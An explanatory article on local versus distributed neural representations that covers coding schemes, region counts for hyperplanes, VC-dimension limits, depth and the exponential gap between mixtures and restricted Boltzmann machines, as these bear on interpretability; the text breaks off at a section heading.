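# Local and distributed representations: the exponential parameter gap and what it means for interpretability

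## What local and distributed representations are

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers, which are its internal representation of that input. In a local representation, each thing has its own number, which goes up when the thing is present. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many numbers, and each number is part of many patterns.

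The distinction became prominent in the psychology of the 1980s, and two later debates depend on it. The first is about size. Mathematicians have proved that, for certain probability models, a local representation can need exponentially more adjustable numbers than a distributed one. The second is about interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by looking inside it. Many interpretability methods search for a separate piece of the network for each concept, which seems to assume that the representation is local. Some people conclude from the size result that these methods cannot succeed.

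### Units, directions and concepts

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. The output is the unit's activation. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, and their number is the usual measure of a network's size.

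A layer with d units produces d activations for each input. Together they form the activation vector, a point in a d-dimensional space that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls activation space. Each unit is one axis of this space, and a direction is a weighted combination of units. Reading a direction means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. A unit in the next layer does the same before it applies its non-linear function, so the rest of the network can easily use information that lies along a direction. Comparing the sum with a threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, called a linear readout. A linear probe is a linear readout that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information.

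A unit can be active when a concept is present without representing it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of a neuron for blue. Its activation must be large whenever the word "blue" comes up and close to zero otherwise, and changing it by hand must push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many real neurons fail this test because they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. For this reason, Barez and colleagues extend the test from single neurons to directions and other shapes in activation space. They define a feature as anything that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it.

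Polysemantic units can make a representation look jumbled when units are examined one by one, even if its concepts are cleanly separated. If one unit represents red and another represents square, rotating the space by 45 degrees turns red into the vector (0.71, 0.71) and square into (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both concepts, so neither stands for a single concept, but the two directions are still at right angles and a linear readout recovers each concept exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point for any set of directions at right angles.

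### The 1986 definitions and the case for distributed codes

Most later writers start from the definitions that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave in *Distributed Representations* (1986). A local scheme uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed scheme, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities. They granted that the local scheme is easier to understand, because the layout of the network mirrors the knowledge in it. They proposed an arrangement they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", in which mental images and sentence structures would sit in separate modules, with distributed codes inside each.

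Their case rested mostly on what distributed codes do without extra mechanisms. People can retrieve a memory from a partial and even partly wrong description, such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician". If every memory is a pattern over the same units, the description activates part of a pattern, and the connections between units fill in the rest. Generalisation comes about in a similar way. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections of the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so its predictions about gorillas change too. In a local scheme, the gorilla unit has its own connections, so learning about chimpanzees doesn't affect it unless the designer adds a process that spreads activity between related units.

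A local scheme also needs a spare unit for each new concept, and that unit must already have suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculated that in a collection of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed scheme can add a concept through small changes to many existing connections, so it needs no new unit.

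The most mathematical of their arguments concerns what they called coarse coding. Suppose n units have to encode the position of a point in a k-dimensional space, and each unit is on when the point falls inside its zone. If the zones are small and do not overlap, only one unit is on at a time, and accuracy grows as the kth root of n. If the zones are large, with radius r, and overlap, the set of active units changes every time the point crosses the edge of a zone. Accuracy then depends on the number of edges, which is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. The combination of active units specifies the position much more precisely, even though each unit specifies it less precisely. The gain disappears when many points are present at once, because several of them fall inside the same zone and the pattern of active units no longer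 separates them.

The chapter also reports a small simulation in which a network with twenty intermediate units learned to connect twenty letter strings to twenty arbitrary meanings. After training, it was 99.9% correct. When the researchers removed one intermediate unit, the network typically became slightly less accurate on several words but did not lose any single word completely. It made 140 errors in 10,000 tests with a unit removed, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

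### Thorpe's coloured shapes

There are more than two kinds of code, although these arguments compare local and distributed codes as if there were one kind of each. The neuroscientist Thorpe devised an example in 1989 that shows this, and Olah (2023) took it up again in *Distributed Representations*. A network has to register which of sixteen objects is in view, where each object is one of four shapes in one of four colours. Each unit in the network is either on or off.

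Thorpe's local code has sixteen units, one per object, so a unit represents "red circle" and nothing broader. Machine-learning researchers call this a one-hot code because exactly one unit is on for each object. The code uses units inefficiently but is very flexible. A linear readout can select any of the 65,536 possible groups of objects by giving weight only to the units for those objects. One of Olah's examples is a readout that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The network can also represent two objects at once by switching on two units. Probes can mislead here, because a probe for "red" will succeed by adding up the four red units even though nothing in the network represents red in general.

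The next code is compositional. It has eight units, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and each object turns on two of them. A unit means the same thing, such as "green" or "square", whatever else is on. A readout can pick out any colour, any shape or any single object, but it can no longer pick out only black circles and white triangles. To do so, the weights for black and circle would have to add up to more than the threshold, as would those for white and triangle, while the sums for black and triangle and for white and circle would have to stay below it. Both pairs of sums contain the same four weights, so the total of those weights would have to be both more and less than twice the threshold, which is impossible. A readout can still pick out 6,902 of the 65,536 groups.

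The compositional code is ambiguous when two objects are present at once. A red circle with a blue square activates the units for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square with a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues had described this difficulty, the binding problem, for two dots whose horizontal and vertical positions are represented by separate units. One remedy is to add conjunctive units, which stand for combinations of features. This doesn't require one unit per object. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network can distinguish the words "wig" and "leg" from similar non-words such as "weg" with just one extra unit for "wi" and one for "le".

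Four units are enough if each object gets one of the sixteen possible on/off patterns. In such a dense code, each unit is on for eight objects that may have nothing in common, so its activity can't be interpreted without knowing the state of the other three. Linear readouts can select only 1,882 groups of objects. They usually can't isolate even a single colour, because a colour corresponds to four of the sixteen patterns, and a linear readout can isolate only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets of four. A designer could ensure that each colour is among those 88 by reserving two units for colour and two for shape, but that would put some composition back into the code. The code also can't represent two objects at once, because switching on the patterns 0011 and 0101 together gives 0111, which is the pattern of a third object.

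The gap between the one-hot code and the other two grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For k attributes with four values each, a one-hot code needs 4ᵏ units, a compositional code 4k and a dense code 2k. Two attributes take sixteen, eight and four units, while ten take about a million, forty and twenty. Almost all of the saving comes from giving up a separate unit for each combination, rather than from giving up units that mean something individually.

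### Composition and superposition

Thorpe's labels for these codes ranged from "local" through "semi-local" to "highly distributed". Olah argues that this scale mixes up two strategies. In composition, several independent features are active together to describe an object, as in the eight-unit code. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by letting their patterns overlap, and the four-unit code is the extreme case. Olah sets aside a third sense of "distributed", rotation, as trivial because it does not change the geometry.

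He thinks that two advantages often claimed together for distributed codes, generalising to new combinations and holding more features than units, compete with each other. His argument is based on counting. A layer of m on/off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer must distinguish 2ⁿ combinations, so n can be no larger than m, and each feature uses up a whole unit. If only one feature occurs at a time, the same layer can hold 2ᵐ features, although recovering them takes a non-linear step. The number of patterns is the same in both cases, so using them to represent combinations leaves fewer for additional features.

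In practice a network can have some of both. The eight colour and shape units have 256 possible patterns, but the sixteen objects use only sixteen of them, because nothing is both red and green, or both square and round. The unused patterns leave room to pack the features more closely, as Thorpe's fourth code, the "semi-distributed" one, does. Units A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Colours share units with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still be combined with any shape. Olah finds it more natural to treat directions, rather than units, as the features of this code.

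The same thing is easy to draw when activations can take any value. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* represents three colours with two units, using vectors 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Projecting onto the red direction gives 1 for red alone and −1/2 for green or blue alone, so a threshold at zero distinguishes red from the others. When red and green are both present, the projection onto each of their directions is 1/2, which is still above zero. When all three are present, the vectors sum to zero, which is the same activation as when no colour is present. Superposition works as long as few features are present at once, and the number of features a layer can represent depends on how many are present together.

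### Two meanings of "local"

Whether the eight-unit code is local depends on the definition. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in the influential review *Representation Learning*, contrast one-hot codes with distributed representations, whose features are not mutually exclusive and can vary independently. Their standard example of a code that is not distributed is clustering, which assigns each input to one cluster. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, likewise says that mixture models learn a localist code, with one neuron per cluster. (A mixture model treats each observation as coming from one of several simple sources.) By this standard the eight-unit code is distributed, because a colour unit and a shape unit are on together.

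Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, uses another standard, calling a unit localist if its activity has a meaning without reference to other units. Roy's example is a well-known model of reading by McClelland and Rumelhart, with units for parts of letters, for letters and for words. Many letter units represent each word and each letter unit serves many words, so the model meets the 1986 definition of a distributed code. Yet researchers generally call it localist, because each unit has a label. By Roy's standard the eight-unit code is local too, because each of its units, such as the one for "green", has a meaning on its own.

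The psychologist Mike Page's *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (2017) removes some of the confusion by defining "localist" relative to a type of entity, such as words or faces. A model is localist for that type if, for each familiar example, at least one unit responds most strongly to it. The compositional code is then localist for colours and shapes but not for coloured shapes. Hinton's lecture similarly defines "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, such as neurons and concepts, and compares the word to "moving", which also needs a frame of reference.

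In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee studied recordings from 14 face-responsive neurons in macaque monkeys. They found that the number of faces distinguishable from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and concluded that the code was "truly distributed". Page objected that they were arguing against a straw man, a cell that fires for one face and stays silent for all others. A cell that responds most to one face will respond somewhat to similar faces, so it carries information about them too. Page also reproduced the exponential pattern in a simulated network that was localist by construction, so exponential capacity does not show that single units lack a meaning.

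Interpretability researchers have shifted the meanings of these terms again. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, uses "local representation" for the hypothesis that individual neurons correspond to interpretable variables, which is Roy's sense. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) also treats single neurons as the local case, and calls the directions that an algorithm extracts from a vision network "sparse distributed". Its 560 human participants found those directions easier to interpret than neurons. But a direction that stands for one concept has a meaning on its own, so if directions count as units, it is as localist as Roy's letter units. The meaning of "feature" varies too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it used for neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and parts of circuits. Spratling (2005), in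 *Local versus distributed*, had already called "local" and "distributed" a poor taxonomy.

Two narrower terms separate the two meanings of "local". In a "one-hot code", each case the network can distinguish has its own unit, and only one unit is active at a time. A "localist feature" is a single unit or direction that stands for one concept, whatever else is active. The sixteen-unit code is local in both senses, and the compositional code is local only in the second.

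### The argument from parameters to interpretability

The argument that interpretability methods of this kind cannot work has three premises.

1. Local codes need exponentially more parameters than distributed codes. Bengio and colleagues put it as a count: with about N parameters, a learner of one-hot codes can distinguish about N regions of its input space, and a distributed code can distinguish a number that grows exponentially. For mixture models they cite a proof by Montúfar and Morton, which compares them with restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of network with one layer of hidden on/off units.

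2. Trained networks use distributed codes in the same sense. The evidence people usually offer is that so many neurons are polysemantic, together with the plain fact that large networks handle far more situations than they have units.

3. Feature-inspection methods presuppose local codes. Probes look for a direction that stands for a given concept, and sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks, learn a long list of candidate directions from the activations. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls the underlying idea the monosemanticity assumption: every item on such a list stands for something that a person can interpret in isolation. Olah explains the attraction, which is that a researcher can study a manageable number of independent features one at a time and never has to go through the exponentially many combinations.

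Therefore feature-inspection methods must either fail on trained networks or need a list of features that grows exponentially.

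## How many regions a set of hyperplanes separates

The first premise of that argument begins with a count of regions. A region is a set of inputs that all produce the same on/off pattern in a layer of units, so the number of regions is the number of cases the layer can distinguish. The count comes from a nineteenth-century geometry problem about how many pieces a set of flat cuts can divide a space into.

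### Units as dividing surfaces

A threshold unit is on when the weighted sum of its n inputs plus a constant is above zero. The inputs for which this total is exactly zero form the border between on and off. With two input numbers, every possible input is a point in a plane and the border is a straight line. With three, the border is a flat sheet. In general, the border is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space it divides. The n weights set its orientation and the constant sets its distance from the origin, so each hyperplane takes n + 1 parameters.

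A layer of m threshold units places m hyperplanes in the input space and labels each input with a string of m ones and zeros. Suppose three lines in a plane form a triangle, and each unit is on for the side of its line that contains the triangle. Points inside the triangle get the pattern 111. Crossing an edge turns one unit off, and leaving through a corner turns two off. No point is on the far side from the triangle for all three lines, so the pattern 000 never occurs. The other seven patterns each occupy one connected region, because the points that share a pattern are the overlap of three half-planes, which is always convex. The plane therefore has seven regions.

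Other kinds of unit also divide space with hyperplanes. A rectifier outputs its total when the total is positive and zero otherwise, so its behaviour changes at a hyperplane. A layer of rectifiers therefore computes one linear function within each region. Each hidden unit of a restricted Boltzmann machine switches on at random, with a probability above one half on one side of a hyperplane and below one half on the other.

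### Counting the pieces

An empty plane is one region. The first line splits it into two, and a second line that isn't parallel to the first makes four. The third line crosses each of the earlier lines once, and these two crossings divide it into three stretches. Each stretch runs through one existing region and cuts it in two, so the third line adds three regions, for a total of seven. The fourth line has three crossings and four stretches, which brings the total to eleven. After m lines there are 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) regions, or 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2.

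Three lines can make at most seven regions. If the third line passes through the point where the first two cross, that point divides it into only two stretches, and the total is six. Three parallel lines make only four regions. Lines make the most regions when no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. This condition, and its equivalent in any number of dimensions, is called general position.

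The same reasoning works in n dimensions. Write r(m, n) for the number of regions that m hyperplanes in general position make in n-dimensional space, and add the last hyperplane to the m − 1 already there. It is itself a flat space of n − 1 dimensions. The earlier hyperplanes cut across it just as the earlier lines cut across the new line, and they divide it into r(m − 1, n − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two. Therefore

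r(m, n) = r(m − 1, n) + r(m − 1, n − 1),

with r(0, n) = r(m, 0) = 1. The step would fail if the new hyperplane could pass through one region in two separate places, since two pieces would then share a region. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) rules this out in a line, by noting that every region is convex. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, credit the inductive argument to the Swiss mathematician Schläfli.

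The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m:

r(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n).

We can check the formula by replacing each C(m, i) with C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1), the rule behind Pascal's triangle. The first parts add up to r(m − 1, n) and the second parts to r(m − 1, n − 1). In the plane, the three terms of the sum are 1, the number of lines and the number of crossings. When n is at least as large as m, the sum contains every binomial coefficient for m and equals 2ᵐ, so every on/off pattern occurs in some region.

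### Hyperplanes against prototypes

The usual example of a one-hot code is a set of k prototypes, or centres, each of which is a point in the input space. The model assigns every input to the nearest centre and switches on that centre's unit. The k centres make at most k regions and use nk parameters.

Ten lines in the plane use 30 parameters and make 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. A prototype model needs 56 centres, with 112 parameters, to make as many. Ten hyperplanes in ten dimensions use 110 parameters and make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, while a prototype model needs 1,024 centres, with 10,240 parameters. The prototype model therefore needs less than four times as many parameters in the plane, but about 93 times as many in ten dimensions.

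| Units | Input dimensions | Parameters | Most regions | Parameters for as many centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 30 | 56 | 112 |
| 100 | 2 | 300 | 5,051 | 10,102 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3,000 | 500,501 | 1,001,002 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 10 | 220 | 616,666 | 6,166,660 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³² |

Many familiar methods are on the prototype side of this comparison. In a textbook chapter on representation learning, Bengio and colleagues list clustering, nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees, Gaussian mixtures and models that predict the next word from the last few. Some of these give each input a degree of membership in several clusters instead of assigning it to one. Bengio and colleagues think this doesn't help, because the model can't set the degrees separately, and the number of regions still grows only in proportion to the number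 of parameters.

Ten hyperplanes can make up to 1,024 regions, whether or not their units have nameable meanings. If one hyperplane separates faces with glasses from faces without, another separates men from women, and each of the rest also marks a nameable difference, the layer has a compositional code with a localist feature on every unit. The chapter's example of a distributed representation has nameable units like these, with inputs such as "woman with glasses" and "man without glasses". It also cites a 2015 finding by Zhou and colleagues that hidden units in an image-recognition network often matched labels a person would choose. So the region count is a reason to expect several units to be active together, but not to expect them to be uninterpretable.

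### Where the growth is exponential

The table also shows that adding units alone does not make the number of regions grow exponentially. In the plane, ten times as many lines make roughly a hundred times as many regions. For any fixed number of dimensions n, the largest term in the formula grows like mⁿ/n!, which is a polynomial in m. The number of regions grows exponentially only when the number of input dimensions grows along with the number of units.

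In their review, Bengio and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a dense code can distinguish up to about 2ᴺ regions with about N parameters. The formula allows 2ᴺ regions for N threshold units only if the input has at least N dimensions. Each unit then has at least N + 1 parameters and the whole layer has at least N² + N, so the number of regions is exponential in roughly the square root of the number of parameters. That is still faster than any polynomial, and faster than the growth in a prototype model. The textbook chapter more carefully describes the number of regions as exponential in the input dimension but only polynomial in the number of units.

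Neural networks usually take high-dimensional inputs, such as images with thousands of pixels, so this condition is easy to meet in principle. But real inputs may occupy only a small part of the space. If all the images in a collection lay on a flat two-dimensional surface in pixel space, each hyperplane would cross that surface in at most a line, and ten units could separate the images into at most 56 groups, however many pixels each image had.

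### Regions without training examples

Bengio (2009) argued in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* that a local method needs separate adjustable parameters for each region in which the function it is learning behaves differently. It also needs training examples from every region, because only those examples set the region's parameters. With a distributed representation, the number of patterns a model can distinguish may grow exponentially with the number of learned features, and the patterns share parameters. Bengio concluded that such a model can generalise to regions with no training examples.

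"Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives" attributes the gain to the reuse of parameters across inputs. A hyperplane runs through the whole input space, so two inputs that are far apart can both help determine its position. For example, a unit that detects glasses can be trained on faces of men and women, old and young, in different lighting. In a prototype model, as in Hinton's local scheme, an example affects only its own centre.

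Suppose ten fixed hyperplanes divide a ten-dimensional space into 1,024 regions, and a linear readout has to learn a quantity that is the sum of a constant and a fixed contribution from each active unit. The readout has eleven unknowns. One example from the region where every unit is off gives the constant, and one from each of the ten regions where a single unit is on gives the ten contributions. These eleven examples determine the correct value in all 1,024 regions, including the 1,013 that the readout has never seen. From the same examples, a model with a separate centre for each region would learn only the values of those eleven regions.

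Now suppose the correct answer is given by the parity function, which is "yes" when an odd number of units are on and "no" otherwise. The same eleven examples give "no" for the region with every unit off and "yes" for the ten regions with one unit on. A readout that fits them as a sum gives each unit a contribution of 1. With a threshold of one half, it answers "yes" in all 1,013 unseen regions and is wrong in 511 of them, which is no better than guessing. The training examples would be the same if "yes" were correct whenever any unit is on.

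The number of regions is the same in both cases, so it can't be what makes the generalisation succeed. Success depends on whether the function has a structure that the units and the readout share. Bengio accepted this, and wrote that if the variations in a function have no regularity, no learning algorithm will do much better than a local one. The claim about unseen regions is therefore best read as conditional. If a suitable regularity exists, a distributed representation can exploit it with far fewer examples than a one-hot code. The success of neural networks on images and language is good evidence that the world often has such regularities.

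### How freely a model can label its regions

The parity example is one case of a general limit. A region is useful only if later parts of the network can respond to it differently from its neighbours, and a small set of shared parameters can't produce every combination of responses. The standard measure of how many combinations a model can produce is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the model can label with yes and no in every possible way.

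Anthony and Bartlett prove that a single threshold unit with n inputs has a VC dimension of exactly n + 1. In the plane, a line can separate three points in all eight ways if they don't lie on a line, but no set of four points can be separated in every way. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line has one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line cuts off the inner point alone. In Thorpe's coloured shapes, the opposite-corners problem stopped a readout of the compositional code from picking out just black circles and white triangles.

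A linear readout of ten units is a threshold unit with ten inputs, so it can freely label at most eleven regions, whether the layer has 56 of them or 1,024. We can count the labellings it can produce by reversing the roles in the region count. Each on/off pattern defines a hyperplane in the space of the readout's weights and constant, and the readout outputs "yes" for that pattern on one side of the hyperplane. N patterns cut this space into cells, each corresponding to one labelling. For a readout with n inputs, Anthony and Bartlett's formula for the maximum number of cells is 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + … + C(N − 1, n)]. With 56 regions and ten units, the maximum is about 74 billion labellings out of 2⁵⁶, or roughly one in a million. With 1,024 regions, it is fewer than 10²⁴ out of about 10³⁰⁸. The true numbers are lower because on/off patterns are corners of a cube and so are not in general position.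 A one-hot code has no such restriction, since its readout can give each region any label by setting that region's weight.

Training usually moves the hyperplanes as well as the readout, which gives the model more freedom, but not exponentially more. The VC dimension of a network of threshold units with W weights and constants is at most of the order of W log W. Anthony and Bartlett also present networks that reach this order, so the bound can't be much improved in general. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one readout has 10,201 parameters, and W log₂ W is about 136,000. The hidden layer can have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ regions, so training can set the labels of only a tiny fraction of them independently.

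If each prototype centre has one extra parameter for its label, k centres use k(n + 1) parameters and can give their k regions any combination of labels. Per parameter, a threshold network can label at most n log W times as many regions independently, up to a constant factor. Its exponential advantage is in how many regions it can distinguish, and does not extend to how many it can label independently.

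This restriction helps learning. For a given accuracy, the number of examples that guarantees good generalisation grows in proportion to the VC dimension, so a model that could label 10³⁰ regions freely would need an impossible amount of data. In their textbook chapter, Bengio and colleagues use this limit as part of the case for distributed codes, arguing that a weak readout pushes the layer below it to learn features that make the useful categories easy to separate. For example, a network often has to pick out all green objects or all cars, but rarely has to group red cars with green trucks. This argument depends on the assumption that the useful categories are simple functions of the features. That assumption favours units or directions that correspond to real properties of the input.

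### What depth adds

The formula so far covers one layer. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), Pascanu and colleagues gave the first bounds that account for a network's depth, and later work improved them. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) made one such improvement in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, where they count the linear regions of rectifier networks. These are the largest connected parts of the input space on which the whole network computes a single linear function.

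Their explanation is that each layer can fold the space it receives. For example, a network with one input x might have two rectifiers in its first layer. One outputs x when x is positive, and the other outputs 2x − 2 when x is above 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives a value that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The next layer can do this subtraction with its weights. It then receives the same value for x = 0.3 and x = 1.7, so whatever it computes on one half of the interval from 0 to 2 also appears, mirrored, on the other half.

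Four rectifiers can fold an interval into four in this way. In a network with five layers of four units, the first four layers can make 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 copies of an interval, and the last layer can divide each copy into five parts, for at least 1,280 linear regions. The same twenty units in a single layer divide the line at no more than twenty points, so they make at most 21 regions. Excluding the output layer, the deep network has 88 parameters and the shallow one has 40, but a single layer would need 1,279 units to make 1,280 regions. In general, for any fixed number of inputs, even one, the number of regions a network can make grows exponentially with the number of layers and only polynomially with their width.

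The extra regions are even less independent than those of a single layer. All 256 copies contain the same five-part pattern, and a change to the last layer alters every copy at once. Montúfar and colleagues call this an "intrinsic rigidity" and suggest it may help deep networks generalise. They also note that the number of parameters still limits the dimension of the set of functions a network can compute, however many regions those functions have.

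All of these numbers describe what a network can do with well-chosen weights. N rectifiers, however arranged, can produce at most 2ᴺ linear regions, one for each possible on/off pattern, or about a million for the twenty units above. The folding construction guarantees 1,280, but only with weights set for that purpose. Montúfar and colleagues show that small changes to the weights do not reduce the number of regions, and concede that a random choice of weights, while it has some chance of doing as well, may have a very small one. Researchers therefore have to measure how many regions a network has after ordinary training.

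## The exponential gap between mixtures and products of experts

Counting regions does not show that a one-hot model needs more parameters than a distributed one, because two models can divide their inputs very differently and still give them the same probabilities. In *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?*, Montúfar and Morton (2014) compare a mixture with four components and a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) with three hidden units, both over two binary variables. The two models have quite different regions, yet each can represent every probability distribution over those variables. Proving a gap in parameters requires a distribution that a small RBM can represent but a mixture can represent only with a huge number of components, and Montúfar and Morton found a whole family of such distributions.

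### Mixtures of product distributions

Suppose a questionnaire has n yes-or-no questions. A completed questionnaire is a string of n bits, and a probability model of the respondents assigns a probability to each of the 2ⁿ possible strings. Because the probabilities sum to 1, a full table of them needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 1,048,575 for twenty questions.

A product distribution treats the answers as independent. It has n parameters, one for the probability of "yes" to each question. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the string 110 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. It can't represent any link between answers. If the second question only rewords the first, consistent respondents produce 00 and 11 but never 01 or 10. A product distribution that gives some probability to both 00 and 11 must also give some to 01 and 10.

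A mixture of k product distributions divides the respondents into k types. To generate a string, it picks a type at random and then draws each answer independently, using the probabilities for that type. If λᵢ is the share of type i and qᵢ is its product distribution, the probability of a string x is

p(x) = λ₁q₁(x) + λ₂q₂(x) + … + λₖqₖ(x).

Each of the k components has n parameters, and the shares add k − 1 more because they sum to one, so the total is nk + k − 1. For the reworded question, two types are enough, one that always answers "no" and one that always answers "yes".

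### The RBM as a product of two-component mixtures

An RBM has n visible units, which hold the string, and m hidden units, which help determine its probability. Every unit is on or off. Each visible unit has a weighted connection to each hidden unit, and there are no connections within either group. Each unit also has a constant called a bias, so the model has nm + n + m parameters.

Write wⱼ for the list of n weights on hidden unit j, b for the visible biases and cⱼ for the bias of hidden unit j. A dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Hidden unit j then receives the total tⱼ = wⱼ·x + cⱼ, and a joint state of all the units has the score

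b·x + h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + … + hₘtₘ,

where hⱼ is 1 if hidden unit j is on and 0 if it is off. The probability of a joint state is proportional to e raised to its score. Nobody observes the hidden units, so the probability of a string is the sum over all 2ᵐ hidden states that could accompany it.

This sum is simpler than it looks. With two hidden units there are four hidden states, which contribute e^(b·x) multiplied by 1, by e^t₁, by e^t₂ and by e^(t₁ + t₂). Since

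1 + e^t₁ + e^t₂ + e^t₁e^t₂ = (1 + e^t₁)(1 + e^t₂),

the sum splits into one bracket per hidden unit. The same thing happens with m hidden units:

p(x) = (1/Z) · e^(b·x) · (1 + e^t₁)(1 + e^t₂) … (1 + e^tₘ).

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Each bracket is a mixture of two product distributions, up to a constant factor. The 1 has the same value for every string, so it corresponds to the product distribution in which each bit is a fair coin toss. The other term, e^tⱼ, is a constant times a separate factor for each bit, so it is also proportional to a product distribution, and the bias cⱼ sets its share in the mixture. The remaining factor, e^(b·x), also has one part per bit, and dividing it among the brackets leaves each a mixture of two product distributions. Montúfar and Morton also prove the converse, that multiplying any m two-component mixtures of this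 kind and rescaling the result gives an RBM, provided all the probabilities are positive. *Discrete Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2013) extends the product form to units with more than two states.

If we leave the same sum unfactored, it shows that an RBM is also a mixture of 2ᵐ product distributions, one for each hidden state. Each component's parameters are b plus the weights of the hidden units that are on. With 20 visible and 15 hidden units, there are 32,768 components, all built from the same 335 numbers, whereas an ordinary mixture of that size could set each component's parameters separately. A mixture with 2ᵐ components can therefore always reproduce an RBM with m hidden units. The remaining question is whether a smaller mixture could too.

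Seigal and Montúfar (2017), in *Mixtures and products in two graphical models*, write RBMs and mixtures with the same formula, a sum over patterns of hidden units. The sum includes every pattern for an RBM, while for a mixture with one component per hidden unit it includes only the one-hot patterns, in which exactly one unit is on.

### Why multiply distributions?

Hinton made the practical case for multiplying simple models in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). He called these models experts, and the rescaled product of their distributions a product of experts. Smolensky introduced the RBM in 1986, and Hinton credits Freund and Haussler with observing in 1992 that an RBM is a product with one factor per hidden unit.

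A mixture averages its components' distributions, and the average can't be sharper than the distributions that go into it. Hinton gives the example of face images. It takes about 35 numbers to specify a face's shape, pose, expression and lighting, and in good conditions people perceive all of these precisely. A few broad components could cover all faces but would be vague about each one, so a precise mixture would need a narrow component for every combination of values. Even with only two settings for each number, that is 2³⁵ components, or about 34 billion.

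In a product, each expert can enforce a single constraint. For sentences, Hinton suggests one expert for tense agreement, another for number agreement between subject and verb, and another for adjective order. An ungrammatical sentence may get a high probability from most experts, but a very low probability from any one of them makes the product low. Each expert can therefore assign a lot of probability to bad sentences, as long as different experts assign it to different ones.

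Suppose the questionnaire has twenty questions in ten pairs, and the second question in each pair rewords the first. Each pair has an expert that assigns zero probability to strings in which the two answers differ and equal probability to the rest. Each expert alone allows half of the 1,048,576 possible strings, or 524,288. The product of all ten experts allows only 1,024, or one in 2¹⁰.

But products are hard to train directly, because Z is a sum over all 2ⁿ strings and changing one expert changes it. Hinton's paper is mainly about an approximate training method that avoids computing Z. In one experiment, Hinton used it to train an RBM with 500 hidden units on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 256 pixels. About a third of the hidden units were on for each image, and the network could reconstruct the images almost perfectly from these on/off patterns. Some units had learned weights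 that looked like pieces of pen stroke.

### The theorem

Hinton's argument explains why products should be more economical, but it doesn't rule out a clever mixture that does the same job with few components. Montúfar and Morton asked how large k has to be before mixtures of k product distributions can represent every distribution that an RBM with n visible and m hidden units can represent. When n is a multiple of four, the smallest such k satisfies the following:

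- If m is at most 3n/4, then log₂ k = m, so k is exactly 2ᵐ.
- If m is between 3n/4 and n, then log₂ k is between 3n/4 and m.
- If m is n or more, then log₂ k is between 3n/4 and n − 1.

Rounding can matter for other values of n. The exact result k = 2ᵐ holds whenever 4⌈m/3⌉ ≤ n, where ⌈m/3⌉ is m/3 rounded up to a whole number.

Two upper limits on the number of mixture components needed to represent an RBM are easy to establish. Expanding the RBM gives a mixture of 2ᵐ components, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ components are enough for any distribution over n bits. The second limit holds because the 2ⁿ strings form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in the last bit. A product distribution can put all its probability on one pair and divide it between the two strings in any proportion, so a mixture with one component per pair can represent any distribution.

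Montúfar and Morton base the lower bounds on the number of peaks in the distribution. A mixture needs many components to have many peaks, but a small RBM can produce an enormous number of them.

### One peak per component

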